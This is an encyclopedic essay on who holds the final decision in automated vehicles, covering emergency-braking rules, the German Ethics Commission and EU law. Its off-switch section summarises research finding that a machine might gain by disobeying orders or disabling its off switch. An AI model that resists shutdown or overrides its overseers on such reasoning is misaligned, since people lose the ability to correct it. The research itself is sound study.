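# Human agency and the right to the final decision in autonomous vehicles and other dangerous autonomous systems

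## What a final decision is and who can hold it

Automated and autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings, select an action and carry it out without waiting for a person. Cars, aircraft and weapons can all work this way. Most such machines operate alongside people who can also act, so lawmakers and engineers have to settle whose choice takes effect when human and machine disagree, or when only one of them can act in time. The choice that takes effect is the final decision. Final authority is the standing right to make that decision, whether the right comes from a statute or from the machine's design. The people involved have their agency at stake, meaning their capacity to set goals, choose between actions and affect what happens through those choices.

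An ordinary traffic situation illustrates much of the problem. Road workers have laid a steel plate over a trench. A car with automatic emergency braking approaches at 50 km/h, its sensors register the plate as an obstacle, and it begins to brake. The driver sees that the plate is harmless and that a van is close behind, and presses the accelerator. The driver's input now conflicts with the braking system's, and the question is which one counts.

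Where UN vehicle regulations apply, the driver has the final decision on automatic emergency braking, but can exercise it only through actions the manufacturer has chosen in advance. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers emergency braking in cars and light vans, requires that the driver have a means of interrupting the braking. Any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency can serve, such as pushing the accelerator to the floor (a kick-down) or using the indicator. The manufacturer lists the actions that count and gives the list to the testing service before approval.

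Such conflicts do happen. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint, one of whom described a car that suddenly stopped on a motorway at 100 km/h. France had already taken the matter to a UN working party in September 2025, after a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports to its market surveillance authority. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the carmakers' association OICA replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking, and pointed out that the car in the Paris crash had been doing 140 km/h in a city. OICA's reading of the rule is correct, but it is of limited help to a driver who has a fraction of a second to work out why the car is stopping.

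Another UN regulation does the opposite and has the car override the driver's press on the accelerator. It deals with drivers who hit the accelerator when they mean to brake, a mistake that older drivers in Japan make eight times as often as other generations. Cars that meet it detect objects in front and behind and prevent the sudden acceleration, as UN News explained in *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. It has been in force since 23 June 2025, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2024). According to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a German expert explained during the preparatory talks that such systems need regulation because they "potentially override the driver". The two regulations are consistent only if a press on the accelerator can mean different things. During emergency braking it is evidence that the driver has seen the situation and chosen,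 whereas in pedal error it is a slip. Blocking a slip does not obviously take a choice away from anyone, but the car has to tell a slip from a choice by the movement of the driver's foot.

### Control, authority and responsibility

Control concerns who is acting on the vehicle at a given moment, authority concerns whose choice prevails, and responsibility concerns who answers for the result. The driver of an ordinary car has all three, and people rarely distinguish them in everyday speech.

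Control, authority and responsibility are easily separated. While the car brakes for the steel plate, the machine has control but the driver has authority, because the driver can end the braking by pressing the accelerator all the way down. When the co-pilot flies an airliner, the pilot in command keeps final authority and, under the international rules of the air, is responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not". A person can also remain responsible after losing any real chance to exercise control or authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider an operator who has full authority on paper but almost no time to decide. They doubt that it is wise to blame that operator for the accident merely for having had the authority.

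Public judgements of blame do not match who has control very closely. In the experiments reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave the machine an average blame score of 75.56 when the car was fully autonomous, and 59.50 or 48.51, depending on the arrangement, when a human shared control.

A fourth term, ability, helps to explain the hurried operator. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review of the engineering literature, adds it to the list and criticizes most studies for looking only at who has control authority, as if the other terms followed from it. Someone can have the right to decide but lack the time, information or skill to exercise it. Much of the dispute over automated vehicles is about how often that happens.

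### The forms of a final decision, and its holders

A final decision need not look like a hand on a steering wheel. It can take at least these forms:

- Command: a person gives an instruction and the machine carries it out, as when a passenger enters a destination.
- Approval: the machine proposes an action and waits for consent.
- Veto: the machine announces an action and proceeds unless somebody objects in time.
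- Override: one party cancels or replaces what the other is doing. The kick-down is a human override, and the pedal-error system performs a machine one.
- Takeover: the whole driving task passes from the machine to a person.
- Emergency stop: a person or the machine ends the current action and brings the vehicle to a halt.
- Rules set in advance: a legislator, regulator or designer fixes the outcome before the situation arises.

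Requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto lead to different outcomes only when the person does not respond. If the driver is looking at a phone, a car that needs approval to change lanes stays in its lane, whereas a car that gives the driver only a veto moves over. Whoever chose what the car does when the driver does not respond therefore holds part of the final decision.

Emergency stops need a similar check. *Autonomes Fahren*, a volume on self-driving cars supported by the Daimler and Benz Foundation, discusses the "big red button" in experimental vehicles. The button returned control to the driver, so it was not strictly a stop. *Autonomes Fahren* treats the button as a sign that human authority ultimately overrules the system, and then asks whether a car that predicts an imminent collision should hand control back at all.

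Overrides also come in degrees. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, under which the machine ignores the driver's steering input for a while, from soft protection, under which the wheel becomes stiffer but a driver who pushes hard enough can still steer. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) describes haptic shared control, in which driver and system act on the steering wheel together. Traded control instead switches authority between them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested a version in which the driver had full authority while applying torque to the wheel and the automation had it otherwise.

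The driver is the most familiar holder of the final decision. A passenger in a driverless car normally decides where to go and little else. A remote worker may hold some powers; EU law allows this for fully automated vehicles but forbids the remote operator to drive. A manufacturer holds part of the final decision whenever it chooses a threshold or a default, or defines which pedal movements count as a driver's objection to emergency braking.

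Legislators and regulators also decide, often years ahead and for everyone at once. UN Regulation No. 152 lets a carmaker fit an off switch for emergency braking, but the switch must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h, and the system must come back on at the next start. The US rule is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a manufacturer may not provide such a switch, except in police vehicles and for a few special modes such as towing. The standard also includes a false-braking test that uses a steel trench plate, so regulators had situations like the opening example in mind. The rule applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029, but the US road safety agency has proposed a delay to 2031, as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency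 Braking Tech in New Cars*.

The machine comes last on the list. Its authority is only derivative, because some person or institution has arranged for its output to override a human input. The arrangement still has real effects, because a driver whose accelerator has stopped responding cannot appeal to the engineer at that moment.

### Levels of automation and timescales of driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the six-level scale usually used to describe how much of the driving a vehicle does by itself. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task continuously within stated conditions.

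| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who must act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no sustained automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1: help with steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2: help with steering and speed together | Driver | Driver |
| 3: system drives in limited conditions | System | System at first; the fallback user once it asks |
| 4: system drives in limited conditions and needs no fallback user | System | System |
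| 5: system drives wherever a person could | System | System |

At Level 3, the fallback user is a person in the vehicle who need not watch the road but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue safely must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, normally a stable stop, without human help. Emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and does not drive the car, so the conflict over the steel plate can arise even in cars with no driving automation.

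The levels describe who does the work, but even at a high level, either the human or the system may have the final decision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles, covers "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can also drive themselves. As adopted, it allows such a vehicle to switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so a licensed driver in the driver's seat may have no right to take over while it is moving.

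The same regulation gives an on-board operator, where the safety concept includes one, narrower powers. The operator may ask the system to stop safely, confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary, or change the itinerary, but may not drive. In the terms above, the operator can stop, approve and command, but cannot take over while the system is driving.

These powers are easier to understand alongside the timescales of driving. The Commission's regulation defines operational functions as those that take milliseconds, such as steering to keep within a lane or braking for an emerging hazard. Tactical functions take seconds, such as choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic or overtaking. Strategic functions, such as scheduling a trip and choosing the destination and waypoints, fall outside the driving task. Older engineering work uses the names control, guidance and navigation for the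 same three categories.

A claim that a human holds the final decision is incomplete unless it specifies the timescale, because a person can hold the decision at one timescale and not at another. The passenger of a driverless taxi makes strategic decisions, such as where to go, but has no say in when it brakes. Emergency braking is an operational decision that leaves little room for human choice. When a car is closing on another vehicle too fast to avoid a collision, UN Regulation No. 152 normally requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the car brakes. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 11 metres in that time.

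### How the human came to have the last word

The rule that a human has final authority is older than automation, and it first settled authority among people. Maritime law long gave a ship's master command on board. Today the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea forbids the owner, the charterer or anyone else to prevent the master from carrying out a decision that is necessary for safety at sea in the master's professional judgement. Its drafters were concerned that owners would press masters to keep to a schedule at the expense of good judgement.

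Aviation adopted the idea. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may also deviate from the regulations. AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, compares this power to that of ships' captains in the days of sail and says it brings heavy responsibility. The regulation joins authority and responsibility in a single sentence, and people arguing for human control of machines have relied on that connection ever since.

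Road law is different in kind. The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) does not give the driver final authority. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can exercise due care and perform any manoeuvre the situation requires. These duties to other road users imply that a driver must have the means to override the vehicle, but they protect the public and not the driver's freedom to choose.

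Two amendments have since loosened the duty. The earlier one, which took effect on 23 March 2016, accepts systems that take over driving tasks if they conform to UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off, according to the UN's announcement in International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*. The Convention itself therefore doesn't require an override for a system that meets the regulations, though the particular regulation may, as No. 152 does. The amendment is often summarised as permission for automation that the driver can override, which leaves out the first condition. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, described it that way when the UN working party had agreed on it.

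The later amendment, Article 34bis, goes further by treating the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver as satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the country concerned, so no state has to accept driverless cars because its neighbour does. Eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, submitted the text in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). UNECE is the UN's regional commission for Europe and looks after the road conventions. The article has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. In June 2026 a UN forum also approved the first global technical rules for such systems,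 according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

The Convention still requires a driver, but Article 34bis creates a legal fiction in which a compliant automated driving system meets that requirement without becoming a driver. The article does not specify who holds the final decision in the driver's place, which leaves the question to each country's law.

The theory behind human final authority comes largely from aviation research. Human-centred automation is the school of design which holds that people are responsible for the safety of a system and must therefore remain in command of it. Its standard references are a 1989 paper by David Woods on automation outside aviation and Charles Billings's 1997 book *Aviation Automation*. Inagaki and Sheridan give its usual claim as "the human must have final authority over the automation", but argue that whether this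 is right depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited. On a strict reading, a car that brakes by itself breaks the principle, since for a moment the machine has decided both that action is necessary and when to take it. Inagaki and Sheridan call this machine-initiated trading of authority, and the driver can take authority back by using the kick-down.

There are now three competing positions on who should have final authority. The first is that a human should have the last word whenever human and machine disagree. The second is that the machine should decide wherever it is faster or more reliable than the person. The third is that people should exercise control in advance, using law, design and limits on use to determine what the machine may do.

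## The case for leaving the final decision to the human

People can want a human to make the final decision even if they don't believe humans drive better than machines. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, expected automation to make roads considerably safer but still objected to taking certain decisions away from people. Its report remains one of the fullest explanations of that objection. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Luetge (2017), a member of the commission, notes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that hardly any broad ethics code for automated driving had come before actual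 regulation.

The commission's twenty rules and the longer account of its discussions contain four arguments for leaving decisions to humans: adults are entitled to run their own lives; nobody's survival should depend on a stranger's programming; people can judge situations that no programmer foresaw; and people who stop making decisions lose the ability to make them. The arguments are independent, and some are much better than others.

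### Self-determination

In its section on overruling by humans, the Ethics Commission said that adults' autonomy extends to decisions that are "objectively unreasonable", such as driving more aggressively or exceeding the advisory speed limit (130 km/h on much of the German motorway network, where going faster is legal). The commission feared a state that would make such choices impossible by design for citizens' own good, and thought that even well-meant safety of this kind could undermine a liberal society. It said that restrictions on freedom require a weighing-up based on democracy and fundamental rights, and ended the section with the words "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." The commission therefore gave neither safety nor freedom automatic priority.

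The same reasoning led the commission to distinguish machines that give warnings from machines that give binding commands. A car that reminds a tired driver to take a break helps everyone and leaves the choice open, but one that refuses to start because the driver has skipped a required break is more troubling. The commission compared it to a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine instead of just laying it out. In its view, people must keep the right to decide whether to get into the car tired or take the medicine, though it allowed that binding commands might be a matter for the legislature.

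Rule 6 applies this to compulsory automation. Introducing highly automated systems, especially ones that prevent collisions, may be ethically required if it would reduce harm. But a legal duty to use fully automated transport is "ethically questionable" if it makes people submit to technological imperatives and degrades them to "a mere network element". The commission was firmer in the discussion section, where it held that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify making automation mandatory. It counted the enjoyment of driving among the things people would lose. A lower average accident rate would therefore not be enough to justify a ban on manual driving.

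### Being ruled from outside

A person might accept a great deal of automation and still object to somebody else deciding in advance whether they will survive an accident. The Ethics Commission illustrated this with a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. The driver of an ordinary car could choose to go over the cliff and die or to carry on and risk killing the children, but in a highly automated car the programmer or a self-learning system makes that choice.

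The commission's objection applies even if the programmer picks the "correct" answer, the one that most of society might endorse. The decision would still come from outside, and it would be made in general terms, without sight of the situation. If this were taken to its conclusion, the commission wrote, people in life-or-death situations would no longer be autonomous but "heteronomous", a term from Kant's ethics for someone who lives under another's law. It warned that the state could become paternalistic by prescribing the right way to act in such moments, and that society would abandon the humanist principle that puts the individual at the centre.

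This argument is unusual because better software would not answer it. A car with perfect sensors and flawless ethics would still be deciding for its occupant. Letting owners choose the car's ethics settings would give them the decision instead of the programmer, but they would still have to make it before the situation arose.

The cliff-road example is weaker than it first looks. The driver has perhaps a second to choose, and the commission itself described the choice as intuitive. It is doubtful that such a reflex is an exercise of moral self-determination, and Kant's work is a poor basis for claiming that it is. The children are subject to someone else's decision in both versions. The commission also thought that one rule imposed from outside, programming a car to keep the number of injuries low, could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory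 vaccination, which is in everyone's interest as long as nobody knows who will suffer the rare side effects. It did reject any rule that sacrifices one identified person to save several others, but on heteronomy it concluded only that such a development "has to be viewed critically".

### Judgement in situations nobody foresaw

In Rule 8, the Ethics Commission argued that a real choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, including unexpected behaviour by the people involved, and that programmers therefore cannot write a standard answer to replace the decision of a responsible driver capable of moral judgement. Under German law, a driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but would not necessarily be culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterwards, whereas a programmer has to write the rule before those circumstances arise.

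Even simple rules can fail. Rule 7 tells designers to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. But the property might be a road tanker that spills its oil, or equipment whose loss cuts off power to a whole region, and people could then suffer more than if the car had protected the property. The commission saw this problem but adopted the rule because it was technically feasible and would work in most cases. That was sensible, but in doing so the commission acknowledged that designers will knowingly use rules that sometimes give the wrong answer.

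Most situations that call for judgement are less dramatic. A driver may need to mount the kerb to let an ambulance pass, which traffic rules normally forbid. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, describes three ways to deal with such cases. Lawmakers could change the rule, the car could hand the decision to a human, or the car could break the rule and produce an explanation afterwards, leaving the courts to judge. The group set strict conditions for handing the decision to a human. That person, whether in the car or in a remote centre, must have enough time and information to decide responsibly, and must never be given a task that humans are unsuited to or that the person hasn't been trained for.

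Those conditions limit the argument from judgement to decisions that allow some time. A person who sees a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road may well understand the scene better than the car does, but has little to contribute to a decision about braking in the next half-second. Unlike the objection to being ruled from outside, the argument from judgement also loses force as machines get better at handling unusual situations.

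### Losing the ability to decide

Driving and surgery both require constant practice. The Ethics Commission worried that with high automation these skills would disappear, and that people could then no longer act autonomously even if they wanted to. Each decision people hand over now may be harmless on its own, but together they could amount to an irreversible choice that society never deliberately made.

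Something similar may already have happened with satellite navigation. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, cites work by Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger that lists, alongside the obvious benefits of these systems, hidden drawbacks such as the loss of navigation skills and spatial awareness.

The commission offered no measurements of its own. If the concern is that drivers will get out of practice, the argument supports regular driving, which is slightly different from giving humans the final decision. A driver who takes the wheel every weekend keeps the skill, whether or not they can overrule the car in an emergency. Giving an override to somebody who has not driven for five years preserves their right to decide but not their ability. The commission shows some awareness of this in its rule 20, which calls for driving lessons and tests to cover the proper handling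 of automated systems.

### What the commission left to the vehicle

The Ethics Commission left a lot to the machine, and none of its twenty rules requires every vehicle to have an override. Rule 16 requires a clear distinction between a driverless system and one in which a driver "retains accountability with the option of overruling the system". Where there is a driver, it must always be clear who is responsible for control, and the vehicle should record each handover.

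Under rule 17, designers must almost eliminate the need for a car to hand control to the driver abruptly in an emergency, and systems should adapt to the way humans communicate instead of requiring humans to adapt to them. Under rule 19, a vehicle must reach a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help.

The discussion section limits the driver's right to overrule when it conflicts with these requirements. If there is no time to hand control to the driver, the vehicle must "by way of exception" keep the control it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, provided that this is safest for its users and others. The commission therefore defended human decisions where a person has kept a role in the driving and has time to perform it, but not in every disagreement with a machine. In the last second or two before a crash, it agreed with those who would let the machine decide.

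### Personal autonomy and human oversight in the EU

The EU expert group made personal autonomy one of its eight guiding principles. Bonnefon and colleagues described human beings as "free moral agents" and said automated vehicles should protect and promote people's capacity to decide about their movements and to set their own standards for a good life. They wanted to protect users from unreasonable restrictions on where they can go and from hidden or aggressive marketing based on their mobility data, examples that have little to do with steering.

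The group also called responsibility the counterpart of autonomy. If the law holds people responsible, it should give them a fair capacity and opportunity to do what it requires. Cars should therefore alert the user clearly and in good time when an override or a handover is necessary, and should never require a sudden one. The group cited a simulator experiment in which the automation failed just before a curve, and none of the drivers, who had two seconds to react, kept the car on the road.

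Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
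- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider may build these oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 mostly gives people the power to intervene, rather than requiring them to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

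The requirement for a safe halt would be hard to apply to a moving car. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is unsafe, so after somebody pressed the button, the car would have to find a gap and pull over. The person would decide that the car should stop but leave it to the car to determine how and where.

Article 14 does not give drivers a right to override their cars. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, its high-risk rules for products apply together with the product-safety laws in Section A of its first annex. The EU's vehicle-approval laws are in Section B. For products under those laws, the Act works indirectly, by obliging the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. Future rules for cars may therefore include human oversight, but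 carmakers today must comply with vehicle law, including the 2022 regulation under which the on-board operator of a fully automated vehicle may stop it but not drive it.

The oversight duties do not yet apply to other high-risk systems either. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products under Section A, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

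### Why a machine might gain from a veto

The arguments so far concern what people are owed, but research on AI safety also offers a practical argument. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that, under certain conditions, a machine built to benefit a person would achieve more by letting that person stop it.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot can take an action whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. Its goal is to maximise this value, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

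A human who knows *U* and chooses rationally will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore obtains the average of max(*U*, 0). By deciding alone, it obtains either the average of *U* or 0, whichever is higher. The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's probability distribution. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. This holds even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, because the human's choice tells the robot whether *U* is above or below zero.

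In an invented example, an action is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. A machine that always acts averages 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. With a perfect human veto, the bad cases are worth 0 instead, and the average rises to 0.95.

If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, both by stopping good actions and by allowing bad ones, the average becomes 0.95(1 − *e*) − 0.50*e*, or 0.95 − 1.45*e*. This is better than 0.45 only if *e* is below about 0.34, so a veto can be worth having even if the human is wrong in three cases out of ten. Most of the loss from these errors comes from needless interventions, because good actions are much more common than bad ones.

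The result changes considerably if the machine becomes more reliable. The right-hand column below uses the same values, except that the action is harmful one-tenth as often.

| | Harmful in 5% of cases | Harmful in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts alone | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| Perfect human veto | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Human errs at rate *e* | 0.95 − 1.45*e* | 0.995 − 1.045*e* |
| Veto pays while *e* is below | about 0.34 | about 0.05 |

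With the better machine, a human who is wrong one time in ten does more harm than good. The off-switch game, sometimes taken as a general argument for human control, also implies that the human must meet a higher standard as the machine improves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were well aware that humans err. If the human's interventions had nothing to do with the value of the action, as with a lightning strike, the robot would have no reason to wait for them. They also analysed a "noisily rational" human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

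Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's consent responds to the value of the action, and P(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human is discerning, and less so when the robot has good reason to be confident and the human often intervenes. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler understands very little, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

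The noisily rational model of humans may overestimate how well people make decisions while driving. It assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In traffic, the decisions with the highest stakes often allow the least time, so mistakes are probably common in those decisions too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's uncertainty about what the human wants should be accurate, rather than as great as possible. A completely uncertain robot would accept correction, but it would be useless because it could not pick out a sensible action to propose.

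### When obedience costs more than it gains

A veto only lets the human stop the machine. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should follow a human's orders, and uses two driving examples to show that the answer varies. A car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

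In their model, a robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives. A robot that uses those orders to estimate what the human wants, and then acts on the estimate, does at least as well on average. It does strictly better if the human sometimes errs, so blind obedience is the best policy only when the human is perfectly rational. The more error-prone the human, the more there is to gain from disobedience in the long run, although the robot also takes longer to learn what the human wants.

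All this assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model left some of these out, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When its model contained irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that followed orders. On the road, a missing feature might be a passenger's car sickness, or the driver's knowledge that a particular school lets its pupils out at noon. A car whose model included neither would treat a request to slow down as a mistake.

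The researchers proposed a test for whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its own model can explain a first order. If the model fails too often, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The researchers advised that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for the time being. This is a provisional case for human authority, based on the defects of machines rather than the rights of people.

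The case for deference also depends on what the human knows. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and proved that not deferring can then be the robot's best choice, even when the human is perfectly rational.

In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the deletion code was written for. Code for the new system would crash the old one, but code for the old system would only fail on the new one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, they score 1 point on average. If it asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old system without asking, they score 1.75.

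The earlier example of the steel plate in the road has the same structure. The driver knows the plate is harmless, while the car may measure the distance to the van behind more exactly. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely be given the whole decision. When each knows something the other does not, no such simple rule exists. Giving the human more information, or the machine less, can even make it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

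Two further papers help show how much the original result depends on its assumptions. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also raised. If the machine can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A car that draws on data from millions of other journeys has many other ways to learn what its driver is likely to want.

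For cars, though, the most important assumption is that nothing is lost by asking the human. Garber and colleagues note that the main results depend on this assumption, but a moving car keeps travelling while it waits for an answer. In the worked example, even a perfect veto stops being worthwhile once the loss from waiting exceeds 0.5, half the value of a successful action. The formal argument therefore supports a human veto over a route, a destination or an unhurried overtaking manoeuvre much better than one over emergency braking. It also does not account for pedestrians, because *U* is the value of the action to the human with the switch.

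### Whose freedom, and whose risk

So far "autonomy" has mostly meant control over the car. In *Autonomy and Automation*, Fossa (2022) argues that the EU experts' definition combines two freedoms that conflict in practice. One is the freedom to make driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to let somebody cross. The other is the freedom to pursue a good life, which often requires being able to travel.

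Conditional automation, in which people share control with the system, better supports the freedom to make driving decisions, while full automation better supports the freedom to pursue a good life. People who cannot drive because of a physical or cognitive impairment are usually poor candidates for sharing control too, so a car that needs a competent human ready to take over is of no use to them. Full automation would let them travel independently. It would also give everyone else back the time they spend driving, and perhaps more choice about where to live. Fossa does not resolve the conflict and thinks engineers will have to accept it for now.

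A rule requiring every car to have a human able to overrule its driving would protect the autonomy of people who can drive at the expense of those who cannot. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the human's right to the final decision on grounds of autonomy.

Part of the conflict disappears, however, when split-second driving decisions are separated from slower ones. A blind passenger cannot usefully override the steering but can choose the destination, change the route or ask the car to stop. In a later paper on route planning, Fossa finds that such choices can matter a great deal. A passenger may want to avoid a road where cameras collect personal data, or a neighbourhood that feels unsafe. Saved preferences are not always enough, because the same passenger may be willing to go through that neighbourhood to reach a hospital. Passengers therefore need a way to change their choices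 during the journey, which a driverless car can provide without a steering wheel.

The interests of other road users are harder to accommodate. The Ethics Commission defended a tired driver's right to set off by comparing it with a patient's right to refuse medicine, but the patient mainly risks their own health. The driver also endangers cyclists, pedestrians and people in oncoming cars, none of whom agreed to the risk. The same applies to aggressive driving, which the commission gave as an example of a choice the state should respect. The commission recognised the interests of others elsewhere, in rule 4, which balances personal freedom against "the freedom of others and their safety", and in rule 9, which forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in them.

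Bonnefon and colleagues held that automated vehicles must not put any category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does, and that benefits such as less congestion or pollution cannot make up for additional physical harm. If cleaner air cannot justify such harm, a driver's pleasure in overruling the car probably cannot either. But their benchmark is conventional driving, so a car with an override would be acceptable if it were no more dangerous to any group than an ordinary car.

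Pedestrians consented to neither the driver's decisions nor the manufacturer's programming, so consent cannot settle which should prevail. A person's claim to self-determination is strongest over choices whose risks fall mainly on themselves, such as where to go and whether to travel. When a driver overrides the brakes in a busy street, most of the people at risk are outside the car, and their safety depends on whether the driver or the machine is more likely to hit them.

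## The case for letting the machine decide

If the driver always has the final decision, the safety of people outside the car depends on the driver. Drivers are sometimes slow, distracted or wrong, and a machine that has detected a danger but has to wait for the driver will sometimes act too late. The argument for machine authority is that people die as a result, many of whom had no say in the rule.

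*Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) cites a 1979 American investigation of accident causes. The investigation's in-depth team identified errors of recognition, such as inattention or a poor look-out, as a definite cause in 41.4% of cases, and errors of decision, such as misjudging another car's speed, in 28.6%. The figures are old, and a human error does not prove that a machine would have done better. But they weaken the objection that a machine that brakes overrules the driver's choice, because a driver who has not seen the other car has made no choice about it.

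A driver who sees the danger must still understand it, anticipate what happens next and have time to act. Inagaki repeats the engineer William Rouse's 1988 point that people who most need a machine's help are likely to have little attention left for dealing with the machine. An assistant that acts only on request would therefore be least useful in an emergency.

Billings, writing about aviation, thought that the user almost always knows more about the situation than the machine does. Inagaki doubts that this is true of ordinary drivers, because they usually get no further training once they have a licence, whereas airline pilots are highly proficient.

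### When the driver fails to brake

Inagaki and Sheridan used a probability model to examine whether a machine should ever take authority without being asked. In their first case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does not brake. The machine can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself.

In the model, quotation marks distinguish the machine's classification from the true state. U means that the traffic situation is unsafe, and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is taking the necessary action, and NA that the driver is not. P("U" | U) is the probability that the machine classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe, and P("U" | S) is the probability of a false alarm. P("NA" | NA) is the probability that the machine detects a driver's failure to brake.

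The machine checks the traffic first. If it finds danger, it checks the driver, and it intervenes only if the driver appears to be doing nothing. A warning then has to persuade the driver to act, which happens with probability P(IA | warning), where IA stands for "initiates action". The probabilities of preventing a crash are:

- Warning: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(IA | warning)
- Automatic braking: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

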